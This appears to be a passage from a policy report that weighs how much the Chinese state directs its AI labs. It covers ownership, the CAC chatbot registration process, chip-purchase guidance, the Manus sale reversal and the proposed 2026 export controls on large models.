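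| Alibaba | Board with a majority nominated by its partners; shares listed in New York and Hong Kong | Golden share in a media unit (January 2023); party committee | City governments, such as Hangzhou (since 2016) | Against, then with: Ma's speech (October 2020), the accepted fine (April 2021) |
| Moonshot | Founder and private investors; Alibaba held about 36% (2024) | No controlling state stake known | No major one known | Against: freer answers on human rights (May 2026) |
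| Zhipu | Founders' group with about a third of the votes (December 2025) | Funds of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu (March 2025) | State bodies and state-owned companies | With: image model trained on Huawei chips (January 2026) |

In a September 2026 advisory, the US government named all four labs as distillers of American models and judged that they had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness" (AP, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and promised countermeasures if the US suppressed Chinese AI companies. Awareness is a weak charge, since a government can know what companies are doing without directing it, and each lab had its own commercial reasons to distil.

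The labs behave like commercial rivals. When DeepSeek offered a model at a very low price in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one of its own by up to 97 per cent within weeks, and Zhipu also cut its prices. DeepSeek priced low again in 2026, when it made a 75 per cent discount on V4 Pro permanent. A government planner might welcome low prices because they can help China win customers abroad, but would have less reason to want Chinese labs to take revenue from one another at home, as they did in 2024.

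They also hire from one another. Luo Fuli worked at Alibaba and then on DeepSeek's models before moving to Xiaomi, where she leads a competing team. A single national project could also move staff between teams, but those teams wouldn't need to bid against each other for them.

Their strategies also differ. Liang has told investors that he puts basic research ahead of short-term profit and will keep publishing DeepSeek's models. Zhipu sells installations and must satisfy outside shareholders. Alibaba can give models away and earn the money back from cloud computing, but it keeps some of its best models closed. *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, an article in the state-run Global Times, links DeepSeek's fundraising to continuing competition among Chinese companies to release new products.

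Shared investors may also make the labs less independent of each other. Alibaba part-owns Moonshot, and Tencent, which develops its own models, put 10 billion yuan into each of DeepSeek's two funding rounds. A few large technology companies could in principle reduce competition among the labs they fund without help from the state, although Tencent has no votes at DeepSeek.

This evidence makes it unlikely that the four companies are secretly part of one programme, but we can infer little from it about how they would respond if the state gave them all the same order.

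### What visitors saw in May 2026

A group of American and British AI specialists spent nine days in May 2026 visiting Chinese companies, including all four labs. Lingua Sinica, written by one of the visitors, warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. The Beijing News quoted an anonymous source at one of the stops who called the trip a chance to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Some meetings took place in formal conference rooms where nobody would have answered a sensitive question, and the visitors met only a few people at each company.

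The visitors did see much that no government would have staged. Engineers were building their models with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although Anthropic blocks its use in China. One researcher took cues on safety from METR, an American institute that tests AI models. Zhipu and Moonshot hosted the visitors informally, over pizza or fried fish.

One person told the author that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) was taking a fairly hands-off approach so that the industry could develop. This is hearsay, but it would help explain why the labs' models differ so much on political subjects. If each lab polices its own output, the results will depend on its culture and markets. Alibaba, for example, has a large bureaucracy used to official demands. DeepSeek's answers grew noticeably more cautious after Chinese leaders endorsed the company and government services adopted its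 models. The author offers this explanation as a hypothesis that needs proper research.

He also came away thinking that the labs, even though they need permits from the CAC to offer models to the public, sympathize more with the economic planners at the National Development and Reform Commission, who want the industry to grow. Managers seemed to assume that they should do as much as possible before an official intervened. If he is right, the labs think their freedom is real but temporary. He notes that the party let the blogging platform Weibo grow in the same way and tightened its control later.

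### "Managed pluralism"

Yu, writing in September 2026, describes China's AI sector as "managed pluralism", somewhere between a single state-run machine and free competition. She starts from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show".

The Chinese state supports AI companies mostly through physical infrastructure. It plans power stations and data centres together, and since 2022 it has steered computing from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and electricity. It also trains researchers and guarantees Chinese chipmakers minimum demand through procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance that steers state-linked data centres away from Nvidia. State and private companies then compete with one another under these conditions.

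Yu's account fits the four labs better than either extreme. DeepSeek could dictate terms to state investors and still adapt its models to Huawei's chips, because officials had made those chips a safer choice without deciding what DeepSeek researched. Zhipu could take money from three cities and keep competing with Alibaba. Yu's account also explains why ownership is a poor guide to the government's influence in China. The government can shape what a lab does by providing electricity and chips, even if it owns no part of the lab.

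Most governments with an industrial policy, not only China's, subsidise energy, research or chips, and few people would call the companies that benefit a bloc. The account therefore depends on whether "managed" is accurate, and so on how far officials would go if a company departed from their plans. Ma's case shows that they can halt a venture and punish the person behind it, but not whether they could make four competing labs follow the same plan.

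## Rules for every Chinese lab: model registration and chip purchases

Two Chinese controls apply to all the country's labs, whoever owns them. Published rules require a lab to file a chatbot with the internet regulator, the CAC, and let officials test it before offering it to the Chinese public. Officials also control which foreign chips a company may buy, and have done so mostly through informal guidance. If Beijing can make competing labs follow one plan, these controls are a good place to look for evidence of it.

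### How a chatbot gets approved

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that generate text, pictures, audio or video for the public in China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase that in practice covers ordinary chatbots and image generators. The filing follows the procedure in a 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to register. From the text alone, a lab might conclude that it only had to submit a form.

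In practice the process is much stricter. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through it in 2024. They described these steps:

1. The lab registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality.
2. If the product is for the public, the lab makes a second filing for the model itself. This includes a security self-assessment, the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
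3. The lab opens test accounts for the provincial branch of the CAC, so that officials or their contractors can question the model before its release.
4. If officials dislike the answers, the lab adjusts the model and they test it again, for as many rounds as it takes.
5. The CAC adds the service to its public list.

The usual wait for a full filing is two to five months, according to Qian's *China's AI Landscape*. An app that only calls a model already on the list needs a lighter registration with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 apps or functions had completed the lighter registration, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

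The accompanying security standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of a model's answers must contain none of them. Labs may not train on a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The model must refuse obviously extreme questions but answer all others, including those on awkward subjects.

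Bit Wise finds in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that political censorship was the main concern of the standard's 2024 draft. The draft required labs to update their test questions every month to keep up with what the authorities censor. The standard is not legally binding, and labs run its tests themselves. But provincial officials often demanded higher scores than the draft required, according to NetEase, a company that sells compliance services. The draft called for 2,000 test questions and a refusal rate above 95 per cent on questions a model should refuse. NetEase advised its customers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent.

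The drafters of these requirements included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, MiniMax and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but not Moonshot or Zhipu.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reports that, according to lawyers, many companies merely register their assessments with a local office. Matt Sheehan argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots in 2024, because officials could test a product before launch and keep it offline. Nobody outside the government can count the rejections, since the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer said that a lab can't really fail, because it keeps changing the model and trying again, sometimes for a long time.

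This is a clear case of a government using blocking power to direct a lab. The lab can escape by giving up the Chinese public as customers, and Bit Wise suggests that some companies may focus on business customers or launch overseas first. Giving up the public would be very costly for a lab that depends on a popular app in China.

A lot of AI work still falls outside the registration system. A lab does not have to register a model that it uses only internally or offers only abroad. Military research is also exempt. Most updates do not get their own entry on the public list. DeepSeek's V3 and its reasoning model R1 share one, although R1 was the model that made the company famous. The 2024 draft called for a new assessment after "important" updates but did not define "important". The CAC seems to stay in contact with labs after launch, so officials may know more about new versions than the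 list suggests. But the system was built to control what the Chinese public reads, and it gives officials little say over what a lab researches.

### Who files, and where

Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the registry, up to November 2025, using two datasets. The first covers generative AI services and separates companies that develop models, by training or fine-tuning them, from companies that only deploy someone else's. The second covers individual functions that generate content, such as a video tool or a virtual presenter, and she used it to see what the leading developers were building. Because the second dataset lists functions separately, her total is much larger than the CAC's count of services.

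Private companies have dominated development and deployment since 2023. State-owned companies have become more active but remain secondary. China Mobile had three models, China Telecom five and the IT group Inspur seven. Universities and government bodies mostly built specialised tools, such as Tongji University's CivilGPT for civil engineers. Among the leading private developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on general text models, while Alibaba filed many tools for online shopping and Tencent favoured entertainment.

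Five provincial-level regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) accounted for more than 80 per cent of the models. Qian links this partly to competition between local governments, which pay companies to file. Between 2023 and 2025, Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million yuan (about $715,000). That is more than the roughly $535,000 MiniMax reported spending on rented computing to train its M1 model, and it could easily influence where a start-up opens its office.

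It could also encourage companies to file models of little value, as Qian warns. A hospital's question-and-answer assistant and a model like DeepSeek's each take up one line in the registry. The records also appear about three months late on average and leave out everything that does not need filing, which would include a large secret project for the army.

Qian concludes that Chinese AI is less centralised than talk of a national race implies. Her data support this for money and ownership, but they are much weaker evidence about obedience, because a private lab that carried out a government order would still appear in the registry as private. She also notes that a group of developers entered the market in mid-2023, possibly in a wave coordinated by the state, but the filings cannot show whether it was. Her strongest evidence against a single plan is that dozens of cities are using local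 rewards to compete for the same companies.

### Similar refusals in rival models

Chinese chatbots from different companies tend to avoid the same political subjects. Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, Baidu's Ernie Bot and Zhipu's ChatGLM, and to versions of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama (*Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, 2026). DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of the questions and Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the American models refused fewer than 3 per cent.

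When the Chinese models did answer, their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. One possible explanation is that they learned from a censored Chinese internet. But the Chinese models refused more often in English too, where they would have seen a wider range of sources. Pan and Xu therefore think that deliberate choices by the companies probably matter more than the training data.

A common content rule is enough to explain these results. Every lab must satisfy the CAC before launch and knows roughly which questions the testers will ask, so the labs' chatbots can refuse the same question about Tiananmen Square without anyone coordinating the labs' research.

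The differences Lingua Sinica found between the labs' models also fit this explanation, because each lab writes its own keyword list and question bank, and provincial offices may apply different standards. If an official in Beijing wrote the answers, they would probably be more alike.

The content rule still forces rival companies to spend money on something that most of them would presumably not build for commercial reasons alone, and no lab is known to have openly refused to comply while keeping a popular chatbot running in China. Beijing can therefore make the labs do the same thing on political speech to the Chinese public. Showing that it could also make them share their models or divide up research tasks would take a different kind of evidence.

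### Chip purchases in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's chips are better for training large models than Chinese chips, so Chinese labs want them. The American and Chinese governments can each stop a sale. The United States has restricted exports of the best chips since 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the limits. In 2025 the Trump administration banned the H20 and then allowed it again.

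Beijing then began to obstruct sales. At the end of July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. In August Reuters reported that officials had asked companies including Tencent and ByteDance to explain why they needed H20s, but had not ordered them to stop buying the chips. According to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*, the pressure effectively blocked sales from around that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero.

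The guidance became more direct in September, when the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips and had begun testing them with server suppliers, but they told the suppliers to stop after the CAC's instruction.

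The H200 has about six times the performance of the H20. Trump agreed in late 2025 to let Nvidia sell it to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. Agarwal (2026), in *China asks tech companies to halt orders for Nvidia H200 AI chips*, cites a report by The Information that within weeks Beijing had asked some technology companies to pause their orders, because it feared they would stockpile the chips before it had decided what to allow.

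In mid-January 2026 officials called companies to meetings and told them not to buy H200s unless necessary. They told customs agents that the chips could not enter China. Unnamed sources quoted by Asia Financial said the officials gave no reasons and did not say whether the ban was temporary. One source said the wording was so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, so the guidance went against their strong commercial interest.

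Analysts suggested that Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, or to gain leverage before Trump's visit in the spring. Both could be true, and the second would explain why officials preferred guidance to a published ban, since they could withdraw guidance quickly if talks went well.

At the end of January Reuters reported that Beijing had approved the first purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, subject to conditions. By July officials had told companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of chips, but had not settled how many. Each company had to state how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total under discussion was below 200,000, less than half of what the companies had requested, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*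 (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought that Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of computing power for training while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received only about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

As far as outsiders can tell, the large companies complied. This is better evidence of state power than DeepSeek's or Zhipu's use of Huawei chips, because the large companies had ordered Nvidia's chips and clearly wanted them. But they had little chance to defy the instruction once customs officers were enforcing it. Chinese labs could also still use Nvidia chips by renting computing in Singapore or Malaysia, and several did.

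### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

When the government tells companies what not to buy, it is blocking them rather than commanding them. It came closest to a command with DeepSeek. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after R1's success that January, the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its next model on the Ascend chips but had persistent technical problems, and it could not complete a successful training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help.

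The company went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei chips for inference, which means running a finished model and is less demanding. The attempt delayed the new model, which DeepSeek had hoped to release in May. If the report is right, officials persuaded a privately controlled lab to take a technical risk that set it back. But DeepSeek had its own reasons to want working Chinese chips, so the episode does not show that it obeyed against its will.

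DeepSeek afterwards returned to American hardware, and no report describes a punishment. In July 2026 officials even said it was among the companies that could buy H200s. Beijing seems to have accepted that it could not get a leading model from chips that were not ready. In June 2025 RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) counted fewer than ten models trained on Huawei hardware. DeepSeek's V4 did run on Huawei chips in April 2026, but that does not prove the lab trained it on them.

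### A published rule and a private instruction

The chip guidance gives officials more discretion than registration does. A lab preparing a filing can read the Interim Measures and the standard, hire a lawyer and look up which competitors have succeeded. It may wait months, but it knows roughly what to change. A company told in a meeting not to buy H200s may not get a document it can challenge or a reason it can respond to.

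Guidance is also easier to apply unevenly than registration, which uses the same standard for every public chatbot, even if provincial offices differ in how strictly they read it. Once each H200 purchase needs approval, officials can allow one lab more chips than another, or approve a purchase only if the lab buys Chinese chips as well. Such a condition would let officials direct purchases without publishing an order. Agarwal reported in January 2026 that Beijing was expected to push companies toward buying Chinese chips alongside the H200s.

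On the other hand, guidance depends on officials agreeing with one another and not changing their minds. Between August 2025 and August 2026, Beijing discouraged one chip, stopped orders for a second, virtually banned a third and then let small quantities in. A lab planning a training run could not rely on any of these decisions lasting. The government has a great deal of power to say no, but it does not seem to be carrying out a settled plan for who should build what.

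### How American limits strengthen Beijing's hand

A Chinese lab has three main ways to get computing power: buying Chinese chips, importing foreign ones or renting computing abroad. Beijing influences the supply of Chinese chips and controls imports at the border. Renting abroad has been the hardest for Beijing to control, and American restrictions have now greatly limited that option.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access to overseas chips could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. These projections assume no new restrictions, and secret rentals are hard to count.

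The threshold for the American data-centre rule of November 2026 is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip capacity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) puts that at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that share work count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a Chinese customer's job between them. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the operator later starts serving Chinese customers at that scale.

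Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, with some exceptions. The data-centre rule applies worldwide, so a lab cannot avoid it by renting in another country. The rule does not cover rentals below the threshold.

Moonshot seems to have been affected early. The News International reports that the company cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia's Blackwell processors through an Indonesian data centre. The article does not name its source, so the figure is uncertain, but the cancellation would fit Moonshot's heavy reliance on overseas computing.

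Suppose Moonshot loses access to rented chips overseas and wants to train a large model in China. It can ask Chinese officials for permission to import H200s, provided that the US government also allows the sale, or compete with Alibaba and other companies for Huawei's limited output. Either way, Chinese officials could help or hinder it in ways they couldn't while it rented chips abroad.

American policy may therefore make China's labs both weaker competitors and more dependent on their government. Supporters of the restrictions can reasonably argue that the first effect matters more to American security, but the second also matters for judging how independent the labs are. A lab that needed little from Beijing in 2025 may need its help by 2027, even without a change of owner or a new Chinese law.

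### State computing and its waste

The Chinese state also supplies computing power. RAND describes a National Integrated Computing Network, which is meant to pool capacity from public and private data centres. Local governments give companies vouchers that reduce the cost of renting computing power, and a state-led fund of $8.2 billion supports AI start-ups. RAND expects such help to speed up Chinese AI, but it credits private technology companies with most of the innovation.

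It also finds waste, including AI chips allocated inefficiently to companies. Labs have too few good chips, so they must ration computing between training new models and serving customers. They must also choose between getting the best results now and assigning engineers to work on Chinese hardware that may protect them from future sanctions. Qian similarly worries that local rewards for filing models cost money that many local governments are short of.

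Pooling computing could eventually give the state much more power to direct AI labs. If most large training runs depended on a shared network, officials could favour one lab or require several to work together in return for access. RAND's account from mid-2025 suggests that China was still far from that. Chips were spread among many owners, and private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance were spending tens of billions of dollars of their own on AI. To concentrate enough computing for a single national project, Beijing would have had to take some from the companies producing China's best models.

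## China's control over AI leaving the country: Manus and the 2026 export rules

Chip guidance and chatbot registration mostly govern what a lab does inside China. The Chinese government also claims authority over which companies, staff and models can leave the country. In 2026 it used this authority to undo the sale of one start-up, and in October it proposed export rules that would apply to every Chinese lab.

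### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out multi-step tasks. The company began in Beijing and moved to Singapore in May 2025, according to the Korean OhmyNews commentary *중국, AI 모델·에이전트 기술 수출 제한한다*. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion.

Beijing reversed the deal even though Manus was by then based in Singapore and its buyer was American. The Commerce Ministry reviewed it first, and officials looked at whether Manus had needed an export licence. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, then led the security review that ended in the reversal (ChinaTalk, 2026). Officials therefore relied on their power to review foreign investment rather than on export law. Under China's Foreign Investment Law, the decision in such a review is final, so a company has little hope of overturning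 it in court.

According to an OhmyNews commentary, the authorities summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, in March 2026, while the deal was in dispute, and barred both from leaving China. The commentary cites no source for this, so the travel ban is less certain than the reversal of the sale. If the report is right, moving the company's headquarters did not protect its founders, because officials could still reach them when they were in China.

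Stopping a sale is a use of blocking power, and Beijing went further with Manus by making the two companies undo a deal they had already made. But there are no reports that officials told Manus what to build. Manus is also known for its agent rather than for advanced models of its own, so it isn't a lab in the usual sense. A foreign sale would be even harder for a lab such as Moonshot, because its founder and most of its engineers live in China.

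The evidence of travel limits on other AI staff is weaker. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. This was private advice, not a published ban. In March 2025 The Information, also citing unnamed sources, reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports to the hedge fund High-Flyer. A company might collect passports to protect its own secrets as well as to please officials. Neither report shows that the state restricts the travel of AI researchers in general.

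### The talks of July 2026

In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu and others about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The talks also covered unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Mondaq's *AI出海与出口管制* (2026), a legal guide written before any draft appeared, describes the plan under discussion as tiered export controls on frontier models, which would cover the transfer of weights and core training data abroad.

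By the time of the talks, government departments had been working on the rules since the first half of the year and consulting research institutes and companies, according to a post by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Officials were also worried about cyberattacks after seeing what models like Anthropic's Mythos could do.

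The draft that followed in October left foreigners free to use Chinese models online. Officials may have seriously considered restricting this access in July and then dropped the idea, perhaps because the labs, which earn money from foreign users, talked them out of it. Or they may have raised it only as one of several options. Either way, the labs had a chance to influence the rules before the government published them, which they would not have had if officials had given an order in a closed meeting.

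### What Announcement 48 proposes

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48. It proposes 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies whose export the state prohibits or restricts. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

The catalogue dates from 2001 and has two parts. CSET explains in the introduction to its translation of the 2025 edition that companies may not export technologies on the prohibited list under any circumstances. They can export technologies on the restricted list with a licence. AI in the catalogue first became a political issue in 2020, when Beijing added recommendation algorithms and AI interface technology after President Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business.

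The new draft would prohibit the export of 6 AI technologies and restrict the export of 17. The prohibited technologies include AI that generates and mutates malicious code, agents built for defence or core government systems, and models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law. The restricted ones include the most advanced large models, some agents, designs for AI chips at 14 nanometres or better, and AI tools that help find security flaws.

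China's Commerce Ministry (2026) gave its reasons in a question-and-answer statement published the same day. It argued that hostile groups could use some of these technologies to attack critical infrastructure, and that controls would help keep AI under human control. It called the revision routine, said it followed international practice and denied that it targeted any country. The ministry also said it had listened to leading companies and that most AI technology would remain free to export.

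Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that the revision is "more than routine maintenance", noting that the draft covers industries in which China has a growing lead (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that give Beijing leverage because other countries depend on them. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 approves of using the list for leverage, calling the technologies the country's family assets and the list a bargaining chip against American export controls. The draft may be motivated by both security and leverage. Its ban on exporting tools that write malicious code is easy to justify on safety grounds, but those grounds are a weaker explanation for requiring a licence for any very large model.

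### Three tests for a large model

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of the total computing involved;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

Core technology includes the weights, key checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture design, and methods for training models faster or running them more cheaply. A lab that keeps its weights in China could still need a licence to send its training code to a partner abroad.

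Press accounts differ on how these tests fit with a separate concern about data. Chinese regulators use "important data" broadly, for information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Bloomberg described the restricted models as those that were trained on important data and have either 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. If that were right, a lab could keep even its largest model off the list by leaving such data out of training.

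The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) went through the draft's annex in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* and found that a model is restricted if it meets any one of the tests for computing, size and ranking, and that important data is a separate ground for restriction. ChinaTalk also reads the three tests as alternatives. So a model with 2 trillion parameters needs a licence even if its training data came entirely from public websites.

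A smaller model trained on important data can also need one, unless the data is lawfully available to the public or makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. The second exception applies only if the important data did not substantially improve the model's ability to help develop core technology in that field, the lab takes security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. The law firm stresses that a model covered by either exception can still need one because of its size or ranking.

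The FLOP test will matter little for now, because the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI figures that ChinaTalk cites. The threshold matches one in a 2023 order by President Biden. Chinese runs fall below it partly because chips are scarce and partly because many Chinese labs use mixture of experts, a design in which only a small part of the model processes each piece of text.

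A rough calculation shows how much this design matters. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for every active parameter and every token, or fragment of text. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters but, as its name indicates, activates about 95 billion at a time. To reach 10^26 FLOP, it would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion

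If the model used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the computing threshold. A Chinese lab can therefore stay well below the threshold with a very large model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, which is presumably why the draft also counts parameters.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. It refers to public rankings by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large platforms, but does not name them. A model can qualify through overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other measures. Rankings often disagree, so officials would have a lot of freedom to choose which one counts.

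### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

ChinaTalk found only four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters in Epoch AI's data, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Kimi K3 does not meet the FLOP test, but its size alone would put its core technology on the restricted list. Moonshot's options would then depend on how the technology left China.

Moonshot has already published K3's weights, and the draft does not cover technology that is already public, so a bank in Jakarta could download and run the model without a licence from Beijing. But Moonshot would need a licence to give the bank any unpublished code used to train K3, or the weights of an unpublished version made for the bank.

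DeepSeek's V4 has fewer than 2 trillion parameters and falls well below the FLOP threshold, so the large-model restriction would not apply to it unless it ranked in the top ten. DeepSeek's low prices could put it there, because a cheap model can attract enough foreign use to rank highly by volume even when rivals perform better. If V4 did not rank, DeepSeek would still have to check the separate entries on data and agents. As with K3, the rules would not affect the weights that DeepSeek has already published.

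More models will cross the size threshold soon. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. DeepSeek and Zhipu already have models near or above 1 trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion. A lab could keep a model just under the limit, in which case the export rule would have influenced its research. It could also publish a large model before the rules take effect, so that the technology is already public.

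The ministry says it will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. It would have to do so for the size test to keep identifying frontier models, because models with 2 trillion parameters may be ordinary within a year or two.

### How a model may leave the country

For a model on the restricted list, the proposed treatment depends on how foreigners get to use it.

| What the lab does | Proposed treatment |
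|---|---|
| Runs the model in China and sells access through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | No technology export licence |
| Supplies a lightweight version for a foreign customer's phone or computer | No technology export licence |
| Publishes new weights for anyone to download | An export, with an automatic licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence |
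| Hands unpublished weights to a foreign customer | An export that needs an ordinary licence |

The first row protects several labs' most important business. Customers send questions to a server in China and get answers, but never receive the model. The US government restricted this kind of access to an American model in June 2026.

The ministry says companies with an automatic licence will in practice be able to export as soon as they file. The arrangement also covers joint research that uses foreign resources, work on international standards and chip manufacturing abroad. The ministry promises extra help for exports to fellow members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China promotes. Officials could therefore make it easier for a lab to serve a country that Beijing wants as a partner.

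Under the draft, a lab could publish a new model to the whole world more easily than it could sell it privately to one foreign company, so the draft's main purpose is unlikely to be ending open weights. But a lab would still have to tell the government before publishing a model above the thresholds, and officials could stop granting the licence automatically. Chinese labs have already seen a filing requirement turn into an approval requirement with chatbot registration at home.

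### Registration and the questions it raised

The restrictions were only proposals, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October 2026, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force and also covers exports that were already under way.

According to 經濟通's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company must register if it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, lets someone abroad use technology from China, or comes under the ownership or actual control of a foreign entity. It must also register in any other case the ministry specifies. Companies have to report the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value.

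The rule on foreign control would cover a sale like that of Manus. ChinaTalk expects that under the final rules Beijing could stop such a deal through export law, without relying on an investment review, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad. It also notes that no earlier revision of the catalogue came with a temporary registration system, and it thinks Beijing wants better information about what companies export before deciding what to license.

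According to the same state-linked post, published on 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, a Shanghai lab, completed registration within a week, along with procedures for open-sourcing models and authorising their use overseas. The post was also meant to reassure companies and contrasted China's approach favourably with American technology bans, so there was reason to choose encouraging examples. Registration is not a licence, although The Business Times called the registrations "approval" in its headline. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe registration as a way for the state to learn about exports and guard against risks.

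DeepSeek registered even though none of its models had reached 2 trillion parameters. The company may have thought that a top-ten ranking or one of the other entries applied to it, or it may have been preparing a larger model. It may also have decided that registering unnecessarily was safer than failing to register, since the rule is vague and companies must judge for themselves whether it applies to them.

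National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists several questions that the announcement does not settle, including when a minority stake amounts to "actual control" and how officials will treat exclusive licences that give a foreign partner almost everything except ownership. Foreign investors may hesitate to fund a lab if officials could later decide that the deal needed their permission.

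Other open questions concern how labs deliver their products. The ministry has not defined a "lightweight" model in detail. Automatic licences cover a lab's own cloud abroad and similar cases in which the risk is under control, but it isn't clear whether a rented server qualifies. This could matter to Moonshot if it wanted to run an unpublished model in a rented data centre overseas. Companies also often update models after delivery, and it is unclear whether each update sent to a device abroad is a new export, a problem Mondaq raised before the draft came out.

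The comment period closed on 15 November 2026. The two ministries are not known to have adopted the revised catalogue in the following days, so the licences and bans were still proposals. The registration duty remained in force. The final text could change the thresholds or the exemptions.

### More command, or a limit on transfers

The rules could be part of a wider effort to bring the labs under government command. Beijing undid a sale agreed between two companies, then drafted a registration rule that would cover similar sales in future. The draft applies to every lab, and some of its terms are vague enough that officials could decide case by case who needs permission. A founder who cannot sell to a foreign buyer, and may not be able to leave the country, also has fewer ways to escape official pressure.

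But the draft applies only to transfers abroad, so a lab that exported no technology would have no duties under it. It does not regulate which models a lab builds, whom it hires or what it shares with its rivals. The exemptions for online services and public technology also protect the two main ways Chinese labs have won foreign users. Labs could comply by serving foreigners from a data centre in China, so the rule would be of little use to a government that wanted to run them.

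The text better supports the second reading. Its effects on research would be indirect but could still be significant. Besides limiting a model's size, a lab might leave important data out of a model it hoped to license abroad. It might also build one model for Chinese ministries and another for export, because a model trained on core data could never leave China. Each lab would make these choices itself, and rivals could choose differently.

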